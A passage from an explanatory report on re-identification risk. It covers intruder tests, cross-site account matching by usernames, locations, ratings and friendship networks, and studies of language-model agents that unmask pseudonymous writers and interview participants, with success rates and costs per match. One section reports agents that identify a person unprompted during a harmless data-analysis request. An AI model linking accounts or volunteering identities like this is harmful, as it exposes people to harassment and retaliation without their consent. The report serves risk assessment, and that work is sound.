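Tudor, Cornish and Spicer (2013), in *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census*, describe a court case as one reason for their intruder test at the ONS. In 2005 the ProLife Alliance, a campaign group, asked the UK Department of Health for detailed abortion statistics. The department withheld the small counts in case they identified someone, but it had no practical evidence that they could. In 2011 the High Court ruled that the figures were not personal data.

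Eighteen recruits, nearly all of them staff of the Office for National Statistics (ONS), acted as intruders. Each had about three and a half hours to try to identify people in draft census tables for an area they had chosen. The ONS had swapped some households between areas, so a count of one in a table might not represent someone who lived there. At a minimum, the ONS required that most claims to have identified someone be wrong.

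The intruders made more than 50 claims, and a little under half were right. Claims about themselves or their families were right 61% of the time, and claims about neighbors 36%. Some people failed to find even themselves because they had forgotten what they wrote on the census form. Claims that the intruders rated at least 80% likely were right only 47% of the time, compared with 67% for claims they rated 60–79% likely, though the numbers were small. In the Manchester test, by contrast, 91% of high-confidence matches were correct.

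An intruder test is good at finding which field makes people identifiable. Elliot and colleagues correctly matched two people using addresses alone, and 18 when they also used the survey file's code for neighborhood type. The ONS also learned from its intruder test which census tables needed further review before publication.

An intruder who succeeds proves that ordinary means are enough to identify someone, but a failed attempt proves much less. If a team tries to identify 50 people and fails every time, the true success rate could still be as high as 6% by the earlier rule of thumb, which would be 60,000 people in a release covering a million. The result also depends on the intruders' patience and sources. Tudor and colleagues' staff searched by hand, on a separate laptop from the one with the census data, and only one of their claims began with information from the internet. Their result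 is weak evidence of what an agent could do, since an agent can try every record for a few dollars each. The ICO tells organizations to repeat the assessment when technology or the available data change, so a test from before such agents existed is due to be repeated.

The test also leaves out most of the harm from wrong matches. The ICO doesn't treat an educated guess, even a correct one, as a disclosure of personal data, because the intruder must have some certainty about whom the data concern. A 38% match between Dana's account and a register entry might well count as a guess. Someone angry enough about her photographs could still go to the address, which would probably be someone else's home.

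## Matching accounts by usernames, behaviour and friends

People can hide their name, age and city on an account, but they still need a username. Many services also show when people post, what they rate and whom they follow. Researchers have matched accounts using each of these, usually treating agreement on something rare as stronger evidence than agreement on something common, as Fellegi and Sunter's weights do.

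### Usernames

If saltmarsh_kite appears on two services, one person probably holds both accounts. If sarah appears on both, probably not. In *How Unique and Traceable are Usernames?* (2011), Perito, Castelluccia and colleagues turned this intuition into a formula. If a stranger would pick username *u* with probability P(*u*), and the population has *W* users, the chance that one person holds both accounts is:

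1 / (1 + (*W* − 1) × P(*u*))

Here (*W* − 1) × P(*u*) is the expected number of other people who would pick the same name. To estimate P(*u*) even for names they had never seen, the researchers trained a model on about 10 million usernames from Google and eBay. The model estimates the probability of each character from the few before it (after "sara", an "h" is likely) and multiplies these probabilities to get P(*u*). The username's surprisal in bits is −log₂ P(*u*).

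The table applies the formula to a billion users, with invented surprisals.

| Username | Surprisal | Others expected to pick it | Chance that one person holds both accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| sarah | 20 bits | 954 | 0.1% |
| norakite | 30 bits | 0.93 | 52% |
| saltmarsh_kite | 40 bits | 0.0009 | 99.9% |

Usernames on Google and eBay averaged more than 35 bits, and at most a quarter fell below 30 bits on any service that Perito and colleagues studied. They concluded that most usernames could single out one person among a billion. That overstates the case for names near 30 bits, where their own formula gives only about an even chance that matching accounts belong to the same person. A match on a 40-bit name such as saltmarsh_kite is much stronger evidence. Even if there were only a 1% chance that Nora had an account under that name on the second service, a matching account there would be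 about 92% likely to be hers.

The formula assumes that strangers choose names independently, but two fans of the same obscure novel might both name themselves after its hero. In their 2015 study of Twitter and Facebook, Goga and colleagues found that about 20% of pairs of profiles with the same username on both sites belonged to different people.

People who change their username often change it only slightly. Perito and colleagues collected 10,000 pairs of usernames that people had listed on their own Google profiles. Turning one name into the other took an average of 4.2 single-character edits, compared with 12 for random pairs. To score two different names, the researchers compared the chance that someone would change the first into the second with the chance that a stranger would pick the second:

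P(same person) = P(*u*₂ | *u*₁) / (P(*u*₂ | *u*₁) + (*W* − 1) × P(*u*₂))

Suppose one person in 100 adds a "2" to their old username, and the "2" makes each name eight times rarer. Among a billion users, saltmarsh_kite and saltmarsh_kite2 would then have about a 99% chance of belonging to the same person, while sarah and sarah2 would have a chance of less than one in 10,000.

When the researchers mixed the 10,000 real pairs with 10,000 random ones, their method found up to 71% of the real pairs at high precision. But the test included only about 40,000 usernames, and the real pairs came from people who list their accounts publicly. The researchers had no ground truth for dating or medical sites, where people may be more careful, so they could not test the method on them.

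Naming habits can connect usernames that look less alike. *Connecting Users across Social Media Sites* (2013) introduced MOBIUS, a method that learns such habits from examples. *Making Thin Data Thick* (Zafarani, 2015) groups the habits by whether they come from human limitations such as poor memory, outside influences such as a person's language, or the person's own traits. If Nora always joined a bird or a landscape to a hobby with an underscore, heron_chess might be hers too. Knowing several of her usernames gives an outsider more to learn from, though each extra one adds less.

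A username can also link an account directly to a voter record. Perito and colleagues examined 2.6 million Google users and found that 70% had a username containing their first or last name. More than 18% had added digits to a name, most often two or four, which suggests a birth year. A username such as nvesely85 would narrow the register of Calder Mills to very few entries. Google suggested usernames based on people's real names, so names may be less common in usernames on services that don't.

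### Places, times and words

Someone who picks unrelated usernames may still post from the same places. Goga, Lei and colleagues, in *Exploiting Innocuous Activity for Correlating Users Across Sites*, a 2013 study, tried to match accounts on the photo site Flickr and the review site Yelp to accounts on Twitter. They got their ground truth by checking which of 10 million email addresses had accounts on more than one of these sites. They then compared three traces:

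- **Location.** They grouped the coordinates of posts into small areas and compared how each account's posts were spread over those areas.
- **Timing.** Some apps send the same photo to two services at once, so the researchers counted posts that appeared within a second of each other.
- **Writing.** They measured how well the words on one account fitted the word frequencies of the other.

The table shows the share of true pairs that each trace found in San Francisco when the threshold let through 1% of false pairs.

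| Trace | Flickr to Twitter | Yelp to Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 10% | 6% |
| Timing | 13% | Not available |
| Location | 60% | 44% |
| Username | 77% | 7% |
| All available traces | 88% | 44% |

These figures make the matching look much more accurate than it was. The pool contained about 75,700 Twitter accounts, and 1% of that is about 750 wrong accounts for every person searched for. The 60% for location therefore means that for 60% of people, the right account was somewhere on a list of about 750. The best combination without usernames put the right account in the top ten for 17% of Flickr users and 1% of Yelp users. The researchers thought it unrealistic to expect such matching to work reliably without a person to check the shortlist.

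Matching accounts by the timing of posts identified few people because few used apps that posted to both services. It was very reliable for those who did, ranking the right account first for everyone with more than four coinciding posts. Matching by username worked well for Flickr but badly for Yelp, where many people show only a first name and an initial. An assessor should therefore not assume that a result for one pair of services holds for another.

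An account with a unique set of locations can still be hard to match. Of the Twitter accounts, 91% had posted from a set of ZIP codes that no other account shared. But matching by location also requires the second account to show some of the same places, and 95% of the people who were hardest to match had no location in common between their accounts. For example, someone might tweet at work and review restaurants across town.

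At the time, only 5% of active Twitter users had ever attached coordinates to a post. The researchers suggested that an outsider could infer the missing locations from photos and text. That would allow the outsider to compare more people's accounts, but each wrong inference would make the comparison less reliable.

### Film ratings

In 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers so that contestants could build a better recommendation system. Each record showed the films, ratings and dates, but no name. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed how someone who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings could find the rest. In simplified form, their score for each record is:

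score = Σ (closeness of rating and date) / log(number of subscribers who rated the film)

The sum covers the films the outsider knows about. Suppose Nora was a subscriber and had told a colleague about two films, a documentary on salt marshes that 100 subscribers rated and a blockbuster that 100,000 rated. If the colleague knows the rating and date of each equally well, the documentary counts 2.5 times as much as the blockbuster. With Fellegi and Sunter's weights, it would count about five times as much.

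The method doesn't accept the best-scoring record automatically. It also measures how far that record stands out from the next one:

(best score − second-best score) / standard deviation of all scores

The method calculates the best score's lead by subtracting the second-best score and dividing by the standard deviation. If the lead is below 1.5, it returns no answer. With a best score of 9, a second-best of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the lead is only 0.4, so the method returns no answer. If the second-best score were 7.5, the lead would be 3 and the method would return a match.

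An outsider who knew eight of a subscriber's film ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and their dates to within 14 days could single out 99% of records. For 68% of records, two ratings and their dates to within three days were enough. Dates helped a great deal, but even without them, an outsider who knew six out of eight films outside the 500 most popular could single out 84% of subscribers.

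In these tests, the outsider's knowledge came from the Netflix records themselves, with errors added, so the results show how distinctive the records are, but not how often an outsider would know enough about someone to find them. Netflix had also published only about one in eight of its subscribers' records, so most people an outsider searched for would not be there. To test this case, Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the search again, and the method usually, and correctly, named no match.

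They also tried a real second source, the public ratings on the film site IMDb, using only a few dozen users to respect the site's terms. They reported the two matches mentioned earlier. The matched records outscored the next-best candidates by 28 and 15 standard deviations, while for nearly all the other users the lead was no more than 2. Nobody confirmed the two identities, but leads that large are very unlikely to be coincidental. The test can't show what share of IMDb users someone could identify in the Netflix data, because the sample was small and the researchers didn't know how many of its members were in that data.

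Rare tastes make a person easier to find, and 93% of the subscribers in the data had rated at least ten films outside the 100 most popular. If Nora reviewed little-known films on two sites, the reviews might connect her accounts even if she used unrelated usernames and never mentioned kites or pumps.

### Spreading matches through a network of friends

A person's friends can identify an account even when everything else about it is hidden. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009), in *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, matched two networks using only the connections between accounts. Their method needs a few seeds, which are people whose accounts on both networks the outsider already knows. It then works outward:

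1. It takes an unmatched account on one network and looks at which of its friends already have a match on the other.
2. It scores each unmatched account on the other network by how many of those matched friends it has, divided by the square root of its total number of friends.
3. It accepts the best candidate if that candidate stands out clearly from the next one and if the same search in reverse leads back to the original account.
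4. It adds the new pair to the known matches and repeats, going back over earlier matches as more evidence comes in.

Suppose an outsider knows which accounts Amir, Beth and Chidi hold on the kite forum and a photo service. All three are friends with saltmarsh_kite on the forum. On the photo service, two accounts are friends with all three. One has four friends and scores 3/√4 = 1.5. The other belongs to a kite shop with 100 friends and scores 3/√100 = 0.3. The method picks the account with four friends, and if Nora uses her own name there, the match also links her name to saltmarsh_kite. The outsider can then use Nora's two accounts to help match those of her friend Dana.

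The process either stops early or spreads widely, depending on the number of seeds. In experiments on networks of more than 100,000 accounts, a run with too few seeds correctly matched at most a few dozen people. Most of the change from failure to success came between 15 and 45 seeds. The exact numbers depend on the network. An outsider who fails can collect more seeds and try again.

For their main test, Narayanan and Shmatikov used 150 seeds to match 224,000 Twitter accounts against 3.3 million Flickr accounts. They checked the results on about 27,000 people whose username or real name was the same on both sites. The method matched 30.8% of them correctly and 12.1% incorrectly, and left 57% unmatched. These percentages give more weight to people with more connections, so they aren't simple shares of the people checked.

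The paper's 12.1% error rate is a share of everyone checked. Errors made up 28% of the declared matches, so precision was about 72% (30.8/42.9).

Even that covers only people with an account on both services. Among users who gave a name, only 24% of the names on Twitter also appeared on Flickr, so most Twitter users probably had no Flickr account. If the method had also wrongly matched 12.1% of the users without one, precision would have been about 38%.

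In 41% of the wrong matches, the method picked someone directly connected to the right person. An outsider might be able to correct these mistakes with a little manual checking.

Later work reduced the need for seeds. *Link Prediction by De-anonymization* (2011) describes how a team won a contest that used an anonymous network taken from Flickr. The team had no seeds, so it compared the most-followed accounts in the contest data with those in its own copy of Flickr. Of the top 30 in each, 27 corresponded, and the popular accounts gave the team enough seeds to start the spread. *An Automated Social Graph De-anonymization Technique* (2014) trained a classifier on a handful of seeds to recognize matching accounts, and its success didn't depend on having a critical number of seeds.

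Both tests matched Flickr data with other Flickr data, which is easier than matching data from two services. Among people verified as using both Twitter and Flickr, less than 15% of relationships appeared on both. All these methods also need data on a large part of both networks, which a company or government may have but Nora's manager probably doesn't.

### Why small tests mislead

In a 2015 study, Goga and colleagues asked what makes an attribute good enough to match profiles across entire networks. They named four properties and measured them on people with both a Twitter and a Facebook profile.

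| Property | Meaning | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Both profiles show the attribute | Names always, friends for 43% of people, location for 30% |
| Consistency | The person gives similar values on both | Real names were available and similar for 77%, usernames for 38%, friends for 34% |
| Non-impersonability | An impostor can't easily copy it | About 1% of Twitter profiles had a lookalike on Twitter |
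| Discriminability | Nobody else's value is as similar | For 60% of people, someone else on Facebook had exactly the same real name |

For a method that uses one attribute, recall is simply availability times consistency. If each person has at most one matching profile, the other two properties limit precision:

precision ≤ recall / (recall + 1 − *D*)

*D* is the share of people for whom no impostor's or stranger's profile looks similar enough to be mistaken for theirs. For real names, recall is 0.77 and *D* is at most 0.4, so precision can't exceed 0.77/(0.77 + 0.6), or 56%.

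The size of the network affects only discriminability (*D*). In a random sample of 850 Facebook profiles, *D* for names is close to 1, and most earlier studies tested their methods on samples like this. Testing on all of Facebook was impractical, so Goga and colleagues searched it for the profiles most likely to cause mistakes. For each Twitter user, they found an average of 320 profiles with similar names.

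That change caused the drop in recall described in the previous section, from about 90% to 19% at 95% precision. It also changed which method looked best. One of the top performers on the random sample had a precision of 4.5% on the harder sample. A small test can therefore lead an assessor to study the wrong method and to overestimate its success.

Goga and colleagues then assumed that each person had at most one Facebook profile and accepted the best candidate only if it matched clearly better than the second-best, much as the Netflix method does. This raised recall to 29%. Human workers who compared each Twitter profile with the ten most similar Facebook profiles found 40% of the matches, at 96% precision. They still found only 58% when the researchers made sure the right profile was among the ten. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the profiles, which often show too little to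 tell whether they belong to the same person. For 7% of people, no public attribute agreed between the two profiles.

At 95% precision, 91% of the pairs the method found had friends in common, compared with 17% of the pairs it missed. Nearly all of the found pairs also had similar names. Lowering the threshold enough to include people without shared friends raised recall from 19% to 33%, but precision collapsed. Without data on friends, recall was only 11%, at a lower precision of 90%.

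People who use the same name and keep the same friends on both services are therefore the most exposed to this kind of matching. An assessor can estimate how many people in a group do so. Nora's professional profile and forum account share neither, so the method would almost certainly fail to link them. That doesn't protect her from methods that use posts or spread matches through a network, because Goga and colleagues compared only public profile fields, one person at a time.

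### Whether newer tests repeat the mistake

Recent studies mostly use language models and other learned methods instead of hand-built scores. Many search larger pools of accounts than the early studies did, but their tests still tend to leave out some of the people who are hardest to match.

*Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025), a study of academics moving from Twitter to Bluesky, avoids the worst of the problem. The researchers had to search 16.7 million Bluesky accounts. They drew 1,500 Twitter profiles at random and looked for each person on Bluesky by hand, so the sample didn't depend on people who had linked their own accounts. They then trained a small language model to judge from names and descriptions whether two profiles belonged to the same person.

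The model scored 0.96 on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the results for matching and non-matching pairs. The score covers only the pairs the model was given, so it doesn't count true matches that an earlier step failed to shortlist. Like precision, it depends on what share of the pairs match. Academics who change platforms often want their colleagues to find them, which makes them easier to match than people who are hiding.

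In the Hacker News test described in the previous section, Lermen and colleagues searched for 987 LinkedIn users among about 89,000 active accounts. The pool was large enough to contain many similar people, so the test largely avoids the flaw of small random samples, but all 987 users had an account in it.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) introduces InferLink, a set of artificial tests in which a language model agent must link an anonymous source to a second source. Researchers can vary one condition at a time, such as how much the agent knows, which real data rarely allow. However, each test contains exactly one true link, so InferLink doesn't test whether an agent abstains when there is no match. It can show which conditions make linking easier, but assessors can't use its success rates as estimates for a real forum.

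People without a match can change which method performs best. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compares EnsembleLink, a language model method, with older record linkage programs on several kinds of data. When the older programs used their own cutoffs, which need no examples of known matches, EnsembleLink beat them on every benchmark except a set of North Carolina voters that included records with no match.

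## Matching accounts by what people write

Narayanan and Shmatikov could match film ratings because Netflix had published them as a table of titles, stars and dates. Nora's nine years of forum posts contain at least as much detail, but it is scattered through sentences about stuck valves and torn kites. Until recently, someone had to read the posts and pick out the facts by hand, which was worth the effort only for a few valuable targets.

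### Style and content

Software could already compare one aspect of free text, its writing style. This method, called stylometry, counts habits that writers barely notice, such as how often they use "which" or "of" and how they build sentences, and then looks for texts with similar counts. Stylometry researchers treat subject matter as a nuisance, because two strangers who both write about kites will share many words.

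Content matching compares the facts and interests in one account, such as an interest in kites, with those in another. It can therefore compare a forum account with a profile that contains hardly any prose. Nora's professional profile, for example, lists an employer, a job title and a degree. A style method has almost nothing to measure there, but a content method can check each entry against her posts.

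Style is also easier to lose than content. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, found that when language models polish people's writing, they keep the core content but reduce the variation in writing complexity by 21–50%. The researchers measured variety rather than authorship, so their figures don't show how many writers would become unrecognizable.

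### Four stages

Lermen and colleagues built a system that matches mainly on content. It has four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads a person's posts and summarizes what they reveal, such as a job, a city or a hobby, much as AutoProfiler does.
2. **Search.** Another model turns each summary into a vector, a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system then shortlists the accounts whose vectors are closest to the target's.
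3. **Reason.** A language model reads the shortlist and picks the best candidate or abstains. In some tests, a stronger model then checks the choice.
4. **Calibrate.** The system scores its confidence in each match and returns only those above a threshold.

The search stage measures how closely two vectors, **a** and **b**, point in the same direction:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

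If the numbers stood for engineering, coastal life and cooking, Nora's professional profile might be (3, 1, 0) and saltmarsh_kite might be (2, 2, 0), giving a similarity of 0.89. A chef's account at (0, 1, 3) would score 0.10 against her profile. Real vectors are much longer, and their numbers don't have such plain meanings.

In the main test, the system searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. In another test, the histories of 5,000 Reddit users were split into earlier and later halves, and the system tried to match each earlier half to the same user's later half among 10,000 candidates. The table shows recall at two levels of precision.

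| Method | Hacker News, 90% precision | Hacker News, 99% precision | Reddit histories, 90% precision | Reddit histories, 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| With reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| With reasoning and sorting | Not used | Not used | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The older method is adapted from the Netflix one. For Hacker News, the researchers reduced each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as employers and programming languages, and gave rare ones more weight. This ranked the right account first for only 5.1% of people. A method designed for film ratings is a weak baseline here, so the near-zero scores show that it transfers badly to text, but they don't show that every earlier technique would have failed.

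Reasoning helped most on Hacker News at 99% precision, where it raised recall tenfold. This is probably because vectors capture general resemblance but miss contradictions. Two water engineers may have very similar summaries, but a model comparing them can detect that one was still at school when the other started work.

The 45.1% recall at 99% precision is uncertain because it represents about 445 correct matches and allows only four mistakes. One or two confident errors could therefore change the threshold and lower recall a great deal. In their analysis of pool size, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% for the full pool at the same precision. At 90% precision, the two analyses differ by only one percentage point, so the recall of about 54% is more reliable for an assessor.

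The Reddit system used sorting to decide which matches to trust. A model compared two proposed matches at a time and judged which was more plausible, over 15 rounds of about 2,500 comparisons. The system turned the results into a rating for each match, using a formula in which match A beats match B with probability:

P(A beats B) = *r*ₐ / (*r*ₐ + *r*ᵦ)

A match rated 3 should therefore beat a match rated 1 in three out of four comparisons. Sorting nearly doubled recall at 99% precision, but it needs many proposed matches to compare. A broker could use it on a whole forum, but it would not help Nora's manager, who cares about one account.

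### Film discussions

The system did much worse when it could use only people's opinions of films. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 users who had posted both in Reddit's largest film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, and tried to match each person's posts in the large forum to their posts in the smaller ones. Recall was 8.5% at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99% precision. The adapted Netflix method matched essentially no one at 99% precision.

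The result depended heavily on how many films a person had mentioned in both places:

| Films in common | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Nearly half the users had only one film in common, even after the researchers excluded everyone with none. If Nora reviewed films under a second pseudonym, a few remarks about popular releases would therefore create little risk of linking her accounts, but the risk would be much greater if she posted years of reviews on both.

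Exact ratings and dates identify people far more easily than conversation does. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, researchers gave language model agents two slightly altered ratings from a Netflix subscriber and asked them to find the subscriber's record among 1,000. GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the original method, depending on how much date error it allowed. Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, with large differences between samples. With four or more ratings, every method exceeded 90%. On Reddit, by contrast, the system had to guess most ratings from a comment's tone, and people often discuss one film over several months.

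### A million candidates

A large service has many more accounts than these tests did. At 90% precision, recall on Hacker News fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to recall at different pool sizes *N*:

recall (%) ≈ 98.35 − 8.88 log₁₀ *N*

The rate falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the pool, to about 45% at a million candidates. A similar trend line for the Reddit histories gives about 35% at that size.

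The Hacker News estimate is for a pool about eleven times the size of the largest one tested. The Reddit estimate is for a pool a hundred times the size of the largest one tested, and it is based on only three pool sizes. Lermen and colleagues call the Reddit extrapolation coarse and advise large margins of error. Rocher and colleagues' more elaborate forecasts were typically off by 5 to 10 points at only ten times the tested size, which suggests how large those margins should be.

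A general service would also have different users. Many could be easy to rule out because they have nothing in common with the target, but the target might say less about work on such a service than on a technology forum. Both estimates also assume a base rate of 100%.

### Agents that search the web

An outsider trying to identify a pseudonymous account usually has no list of people who might own it. To test this case, Lermen and colleagues took 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarized each person's posts, removed names, handles and personal websites, and gave the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, for a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%, and abstained on nearly all the rest.

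These people had little reason to be careful, and the summaries still contained employers, universities, colleagues' names and local businesses. On two small Reddit samples, the agent did worse:

- Among 36 people who had posted on a forum about software careers, it named nine correctly and one wrongly. Without direct identifiers, many of their posts contained only generic remarks about the industry.
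- Among 25 academics, it named 13 correctly and five wrongly, so its precision was only 72%.

Nora mostly writes about kites and has never named her employer, so the 67% figure is probably much too high for her. She is more like the software workers. The agent found a quarter of them, although they too had once posted a link to their own profile.

### The scientists' interviews

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, including 125 with scientists, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work and used an LLM agent to search for the publications. The agent returned seven high-confidence matches, and Li accepted six after comparing the methods, timelines and teams by hand.

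These six matches are to publications, so they don't all identify the speaker. A dissertation has one author, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates unless something else in the interview points to one of them.

Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 scientists who had talked about past research. It named 11, and they judged nine of the names correct. In the other two cases, they found the interview contradicted the person's academic profile. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* also confirmed six scientists but couldn't determine whether they were the same six Li had found.

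Nobody outside Anthropic could check these matches against the participants' real names. A careful reader can reject a candidate who contradicts the interview, but a colleague in the same laboratory might fit almost as well. The percentages also depend on which interviews the researchers counted. Six of 24 is 25%, but six of all 125 scientists is about 5%, and nine of 125 is about 7%.

Li told Anthropic about the problem a day after the release. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw interviews published and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described its redactions as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had told participants in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them. They could reasonably have taken that to mean that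 nobody could identify them.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* adds two smaller cases. An agent put names to 10 of 40 search histories that AOL, an internet company, had released in 2006, and the researchers found public evidence supporting each name. They had picked the 40 from about 1.6 million long histories because these contained repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, so the 25% success rate can't be applied to typical histories. In 30 masked chatbot conversations, the agent identified one person. The researchers could confirm that match because the conversations came from a group of at most 12 people whom they knew.

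### Interviews with known answers

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) came closest to repeating these tests with ground truth. The study used 822 people who had held public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit under their real names. A language model wrote a fictional interview with each person, based on facts from web pages the person had linked to. Human judges could not tell these interviews from Anthropic's real ones.

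Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of models and settings. The best five found the right person for 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. An agent could suggest several people, and its answer counted as correct if any of them was right. Of the suggestions that the six strongest agents rated as high-confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. An outsider could therefore discard most of the wrong names without checking them by hand, though other models' ratings were much less reliable.

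Finding the right web page was the hard part. Once the person's name appeared in the search results, the agents got the answer right 91% of the time, but even the agent that searched best retrieved the name for only 53% of interviews. Professors, whose research and employers are easy to find online, were the most exposed, with an average recall of 51% for high-confidence answers, compared with 6% for actors. An assessor therefore needs to consider what other information about people is on the web, as well as what they have posted.

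About 90% of the high-confidence names for professors were correct, which suggests that most of the hand-checked matches between interviews and scientists were right too. Only 48% of the high-confidence names for actors were correct, so similar confidence about a member of another profession would deserve much less trust.

Wen and Li also searched for all 1,250 real participants and found 43, or 3.4%. They accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, with high confidence in at least two. This removes many random errors, but an agent can make the same mistake in every run.

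The gap between 3.4% and 48% has several causes. The people behind the invented interviews had publicized themselves online, and the model that wrote the interviews was told to include as many of their details as it naturally could. The search for the real participants also used a smaller model and a stricter rule. For ordinary professionals, the risk from a strong agent is probably above 3.4%, but nothing in the study suggests it is near 48%.

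### Recognizing a writer without searching

Some models can identify a writer using only information from their training. In Wen and Li's test, three models whose weights anyone can download still identified 15% to 28% of people with web search turned off.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked newer models to name the writer of a single text without web access, a list of candidates or writing samples. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, named the writers of 55% of 15,136 confidential reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Only one of the researchers, who had helped run the conference, had access to the reviewers' names.

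Fable 5.2 also gave the right username for 31% of new Reddit comments, up from 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released less than two months earlier. A correct username links a comment to an account but doesn't by itself re-identify anyone. But if Nora described the contamination report in an unsigned comment elsewhere, a model exposed to her forum posts might attribute the comment to saltmarsh_kite.

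The risk falls mainly on people who write a lot in public. Fable 5.2 identified the author of 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of those by people who hadn't posted there. When asked, a model's rating of its familiarity with a name or username predicted its success better than the number of posts did. An assessor can use these ratings to quickly estimate which accounts in a group are most exposed.

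Both style and content helped the models. When Desai and colleagues had another model reword texts to disguise their style but keep their meaning, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments. On a smaller set of confidential reviews, the accuracy of both Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon fell from about 41% to 15%. On research papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%, presumably because a paper's content often points to its authors.

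A list of possible authors makes the task easier. On a sample of 2,000 conference reviews, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 55% to 76% when it was given the public list of 3,672 reviewers to choose from. Nora's manager has a staff list, but it would help much less, because a model is unlikely to have seen anything the staff wrote under their own names.

### Whether the models had memorized the answers

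These results complicate an objection to Lermen and colleagues' tests. Their Hacker News users had publicly linked to their LinkedIn pages, and those links may have been in a model's training data. The model could then have recalled a connection that the researchers had removed from the test. Real pseudonymous users have published no such link, so this recall would make the tests look more successful than an attempt to match Nora's accounts would be.

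The models did better when they reasoned for longer, which Lermen and colleagues take as evidence that memory alone can't explain the results. Desai and colleagues' findings weaken that argument. On 19 Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 had only partly memorized, its accuracy rose from 8% to 44% when it reasoned for as long as possible, although it had no new information. Longer reasoning can evidently help a model recall what it has partly memorized.

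Lermen and colleagues also argue that memorization doesn't make the threat less real, because many models train on social media. That is true of memorized posts, which could help a model recognize someone who never linked their accounts, but not of memorized links between accounts. The results on conference reviews avoid this problem because neither the reviews nor their writers' names were ever public. They show that a model can recognize the author of a text it has never seen. But reviewers publish research under their own names, so a model has far more of their identified writing to learn from than it has for most forum users.

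### Identification that nobody asked for

An agent may also identify someone during ordinary work. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* tested this with its InferLink tasks. Each task has two tables of ten records, one with identities and one without, and one person appears in both. The tables share five attributes, two of which are rare enough to identify that person.

The researchers kept the tables the same and changed only the request. In the harmless version of one task, they asked the agent whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. In other versions, they asked it to find anyone who appeared in both tables, or to find one particular customer's anonymous record. The table shows how often each model identified the right person across 60 tasks.

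| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

Suppose the utility company where Nora works gives an agent an anonymous safety survey and a list of staff overtime, and asks whether tired employees report more problems. The agent might match rows by department and shift to answer this, and mention that the respondent who complained about contamination must be Nora. Her manager would then learn who complained without having tried to find out.

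The tables have only ten records and two revealing attributes, which makes linking much easier than it would be with most company data, so the percentages don't predict how often this happens at work. But they show that the models differ greatly, and that an organization can't assume its anonymous data are safe just because no employee asks an agent to identify anyone.

### The cost of each match

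Li's attempts took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50 each, compared with $1 to $4 for Lermen and colleagues' agent. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) reports an average of $2.24 and 17 minutes for records of people's movements. Recognizing a writer from memory probably costs even less. Desai and colleagues paid about three cents per text to have GPT-6.1 Sol judge whether a person or an AI had written it, using nearly the same instructions as in their test of naming authors.

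An outsider who wants results has to pay for the failures too. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, each correct match costs *c*/*p* on average:

- For the Hacker News users, at $1 to $4 an attempt and 67% recall, a correct match costs about $1.50 to $6.
- For the software workers, at 25% recall, it costs $4 to $16.
- If an agent could find 3.4% of Anthropic's participants at $0.50 an attempt, each would cost about $15.

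Checking the matches can cost more than finding them. If an investigator earns $50 an hour and spends ten minutes on each proposed name, that adds about $8 per name.

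## Matching accounts to voter records

An outsider who has a name for an account can use a voter register to find a street address and birth date. Because many people share a name, the outsider still has to choose the right entry. Some researchers have narrowed the choice by using friendships to work out who lives in a city. Others keep only names that are unique in a place. Companies have linked registers to phones and Facebook profiles on a much larger scale, with less attention to errors.

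### A city of 70,000 people

In 2015, Minkus and colleagues tried to find Facebook profiles for everyone on the voter register they had bought for $35, which covered a city of about 70,000 people. They first searched by name alone for 100 randomly chosen voters. Only six had exactly one profile under their name, while 12 had none and 32 had more than 100.

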